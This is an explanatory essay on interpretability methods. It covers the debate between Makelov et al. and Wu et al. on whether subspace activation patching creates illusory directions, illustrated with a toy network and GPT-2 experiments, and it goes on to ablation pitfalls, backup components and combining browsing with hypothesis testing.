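*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a network of three hidden units that copies its input to show how this can go wrong. For an input *x*, the units' activations are (*x*, 0, *x*). Their output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the output is 0·*x* + 2·0 + 1·*x* = *x*. Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first is disconnected because its weight is 0. The second is dormant because its activation is always 0, although it would affect the output if that activation changed.

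Suppose an experimenter patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch succeeds completely without changing the third unit. The first unit's activation differs between the two runs, and the patch transfers half of that difference to the second unit, which is dormant.

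Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The prompt introduces Mary and John, mentions John again as the one giving away some milk, and ends just before the recipient's name. The model answers "Mary". Earlier research had traced this to attention heads that signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and had found no significant role for one MLP layer between those heads. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that represents the order of the names in that layer, and for another in the residual stream. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

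| What the patch replaced | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half the preference for that answer. Most of that effect disappeared after removing the part of the direction that cannot reach the output, while the residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect under the same test. The MLP layer has 3,072 units but writes only 768 numbers to the stream, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions can vary without changing the output, which leaves plenty of room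 for misleading directions.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they reject the word "illusion". They think such directions reflect how networks spread information over many units. They also argue that the test for an illusion can reject a good direction. In the three-unit network, patching along the third unit gives 5, as it should, but removing the disconnected part of that direction lowers the output to 1.8.

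That figure depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the remaining direction shorter than 1, although the patching formula assumes a length of 1. With the length restored, the third unit gives 5 again, but the misleading direction also gives 5. Either way, the test cannot identify the right direction. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction between the two directions artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer would swap their roles.

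The evidence from GPT-2 therefore matters more. Wu and colleagues say that a patch that flips only 4.2% of answers has failed to find anything, and that the preference measure can change a lot while the answers stay the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so a partial shift from one is meaningful. The shift is not trivial, since the model favours the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and a 46.7% reduction (on the measure's logarithmic scale) would lower that to about 6 to 1.

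The two groups agree on most of the facts. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they flipped about 70% of answers by intervening in the residual stream and 4% by intervening in the MLP. Whether the MLP direction is an illusion or the result of a failed search, it is a poor guide to how GPT-2 normally does the task. Wu and colleagues also criticize a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, because Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Testing a hypothesis on the data that produced it is as much a risk with causal methods as with plots.

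### Edits out of range and effects that go missing

In the three-unit network, the misleading patch set the second unit to 2, a value no input produces. In GPT-2, the patch made the MLP write a strong signal about the order of the names, opposite to the one it writes in normal runs. Such an edit shows what later layers can respond to, which may differ from what they respond to in practice. Several interventions in the table of cases carry some of this risk, including the Dallas experiment, which set features to negative multiples of their normal values. A simple check is to plot the edited activations among ordinary ones, as Makelov and colleagues did to diagnose the MLP patch.

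Ablation can also make the opposite error and miss a real effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two units, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Ablating either unit alone changes nothing, because the other still carries the input. An experimenter who tried them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Ablating both fixes the output at 0. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 also reveals A's influence, because the output changes to 1.

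In that example both units are active all along. Large language models can also have backup components that are normally inactive and take over only after an ablation. Researchers call this the hydra effect. Kamath and colleagues suspected similar compensation among the attention heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku. An ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that a component has no role, unless the experimenter has also looked for backups.

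Relying on interventions alone is also a problem because they need a target. An analyst who runs only planned tests may never notice what else the data contains, a danger Buja and colleagues call "missed discovery". For example, a study of line widths would have had no reason to test the head that compares line breaks on years such as 1776. The researchers noticed its behaviour on years by browsing ordinary text.

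### Looking and testing in turn

When Luger and colleagues studied the head that picks out the foreign city, odd cases in real text led them to write their own sentences. In one of these, "Madrid" attended to Messi rather than to Modrić, who had played for Real Madrid. This suggested a rule, which they tested on new sentences before returning to an example from real text that it did not seem to cover.

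The Othello-GPT experiments measured an effect on the output, a step missing here. Their prediction was also unusually strict because the rules of Othello determine which moves should become legal after an edit. Few language tasks offer such a precise standard, but a researcher can still write down the expected answer before the edit, apply the same edit along random directions, and count both failures and successes.

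Language models can take over part of this work. Luger and colleagues suggest that if a researcher can describe in words what a head does, a model could check every example against the description and flag those that don't fit. But automated searches make more comparisons, so they can produce more false positives. If an AI agent tested the 36,000 heads on Neuronpedia for a behaviour that none of them has, about 1,800 would pass by chance at the 5% level. Agents therefore need fresh data and decoys at least as much as people do.

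A grader also needs a description to work from, and Luger and colleagues could not write a precise enough one for the head that helps answer multiple-choice questions. They advise researchers to spend a few hours browsing heads because "there's intuition that only comes from looking". This advice comes from their experience as the tool's builders, and they did not compare their browsing with an automated search.
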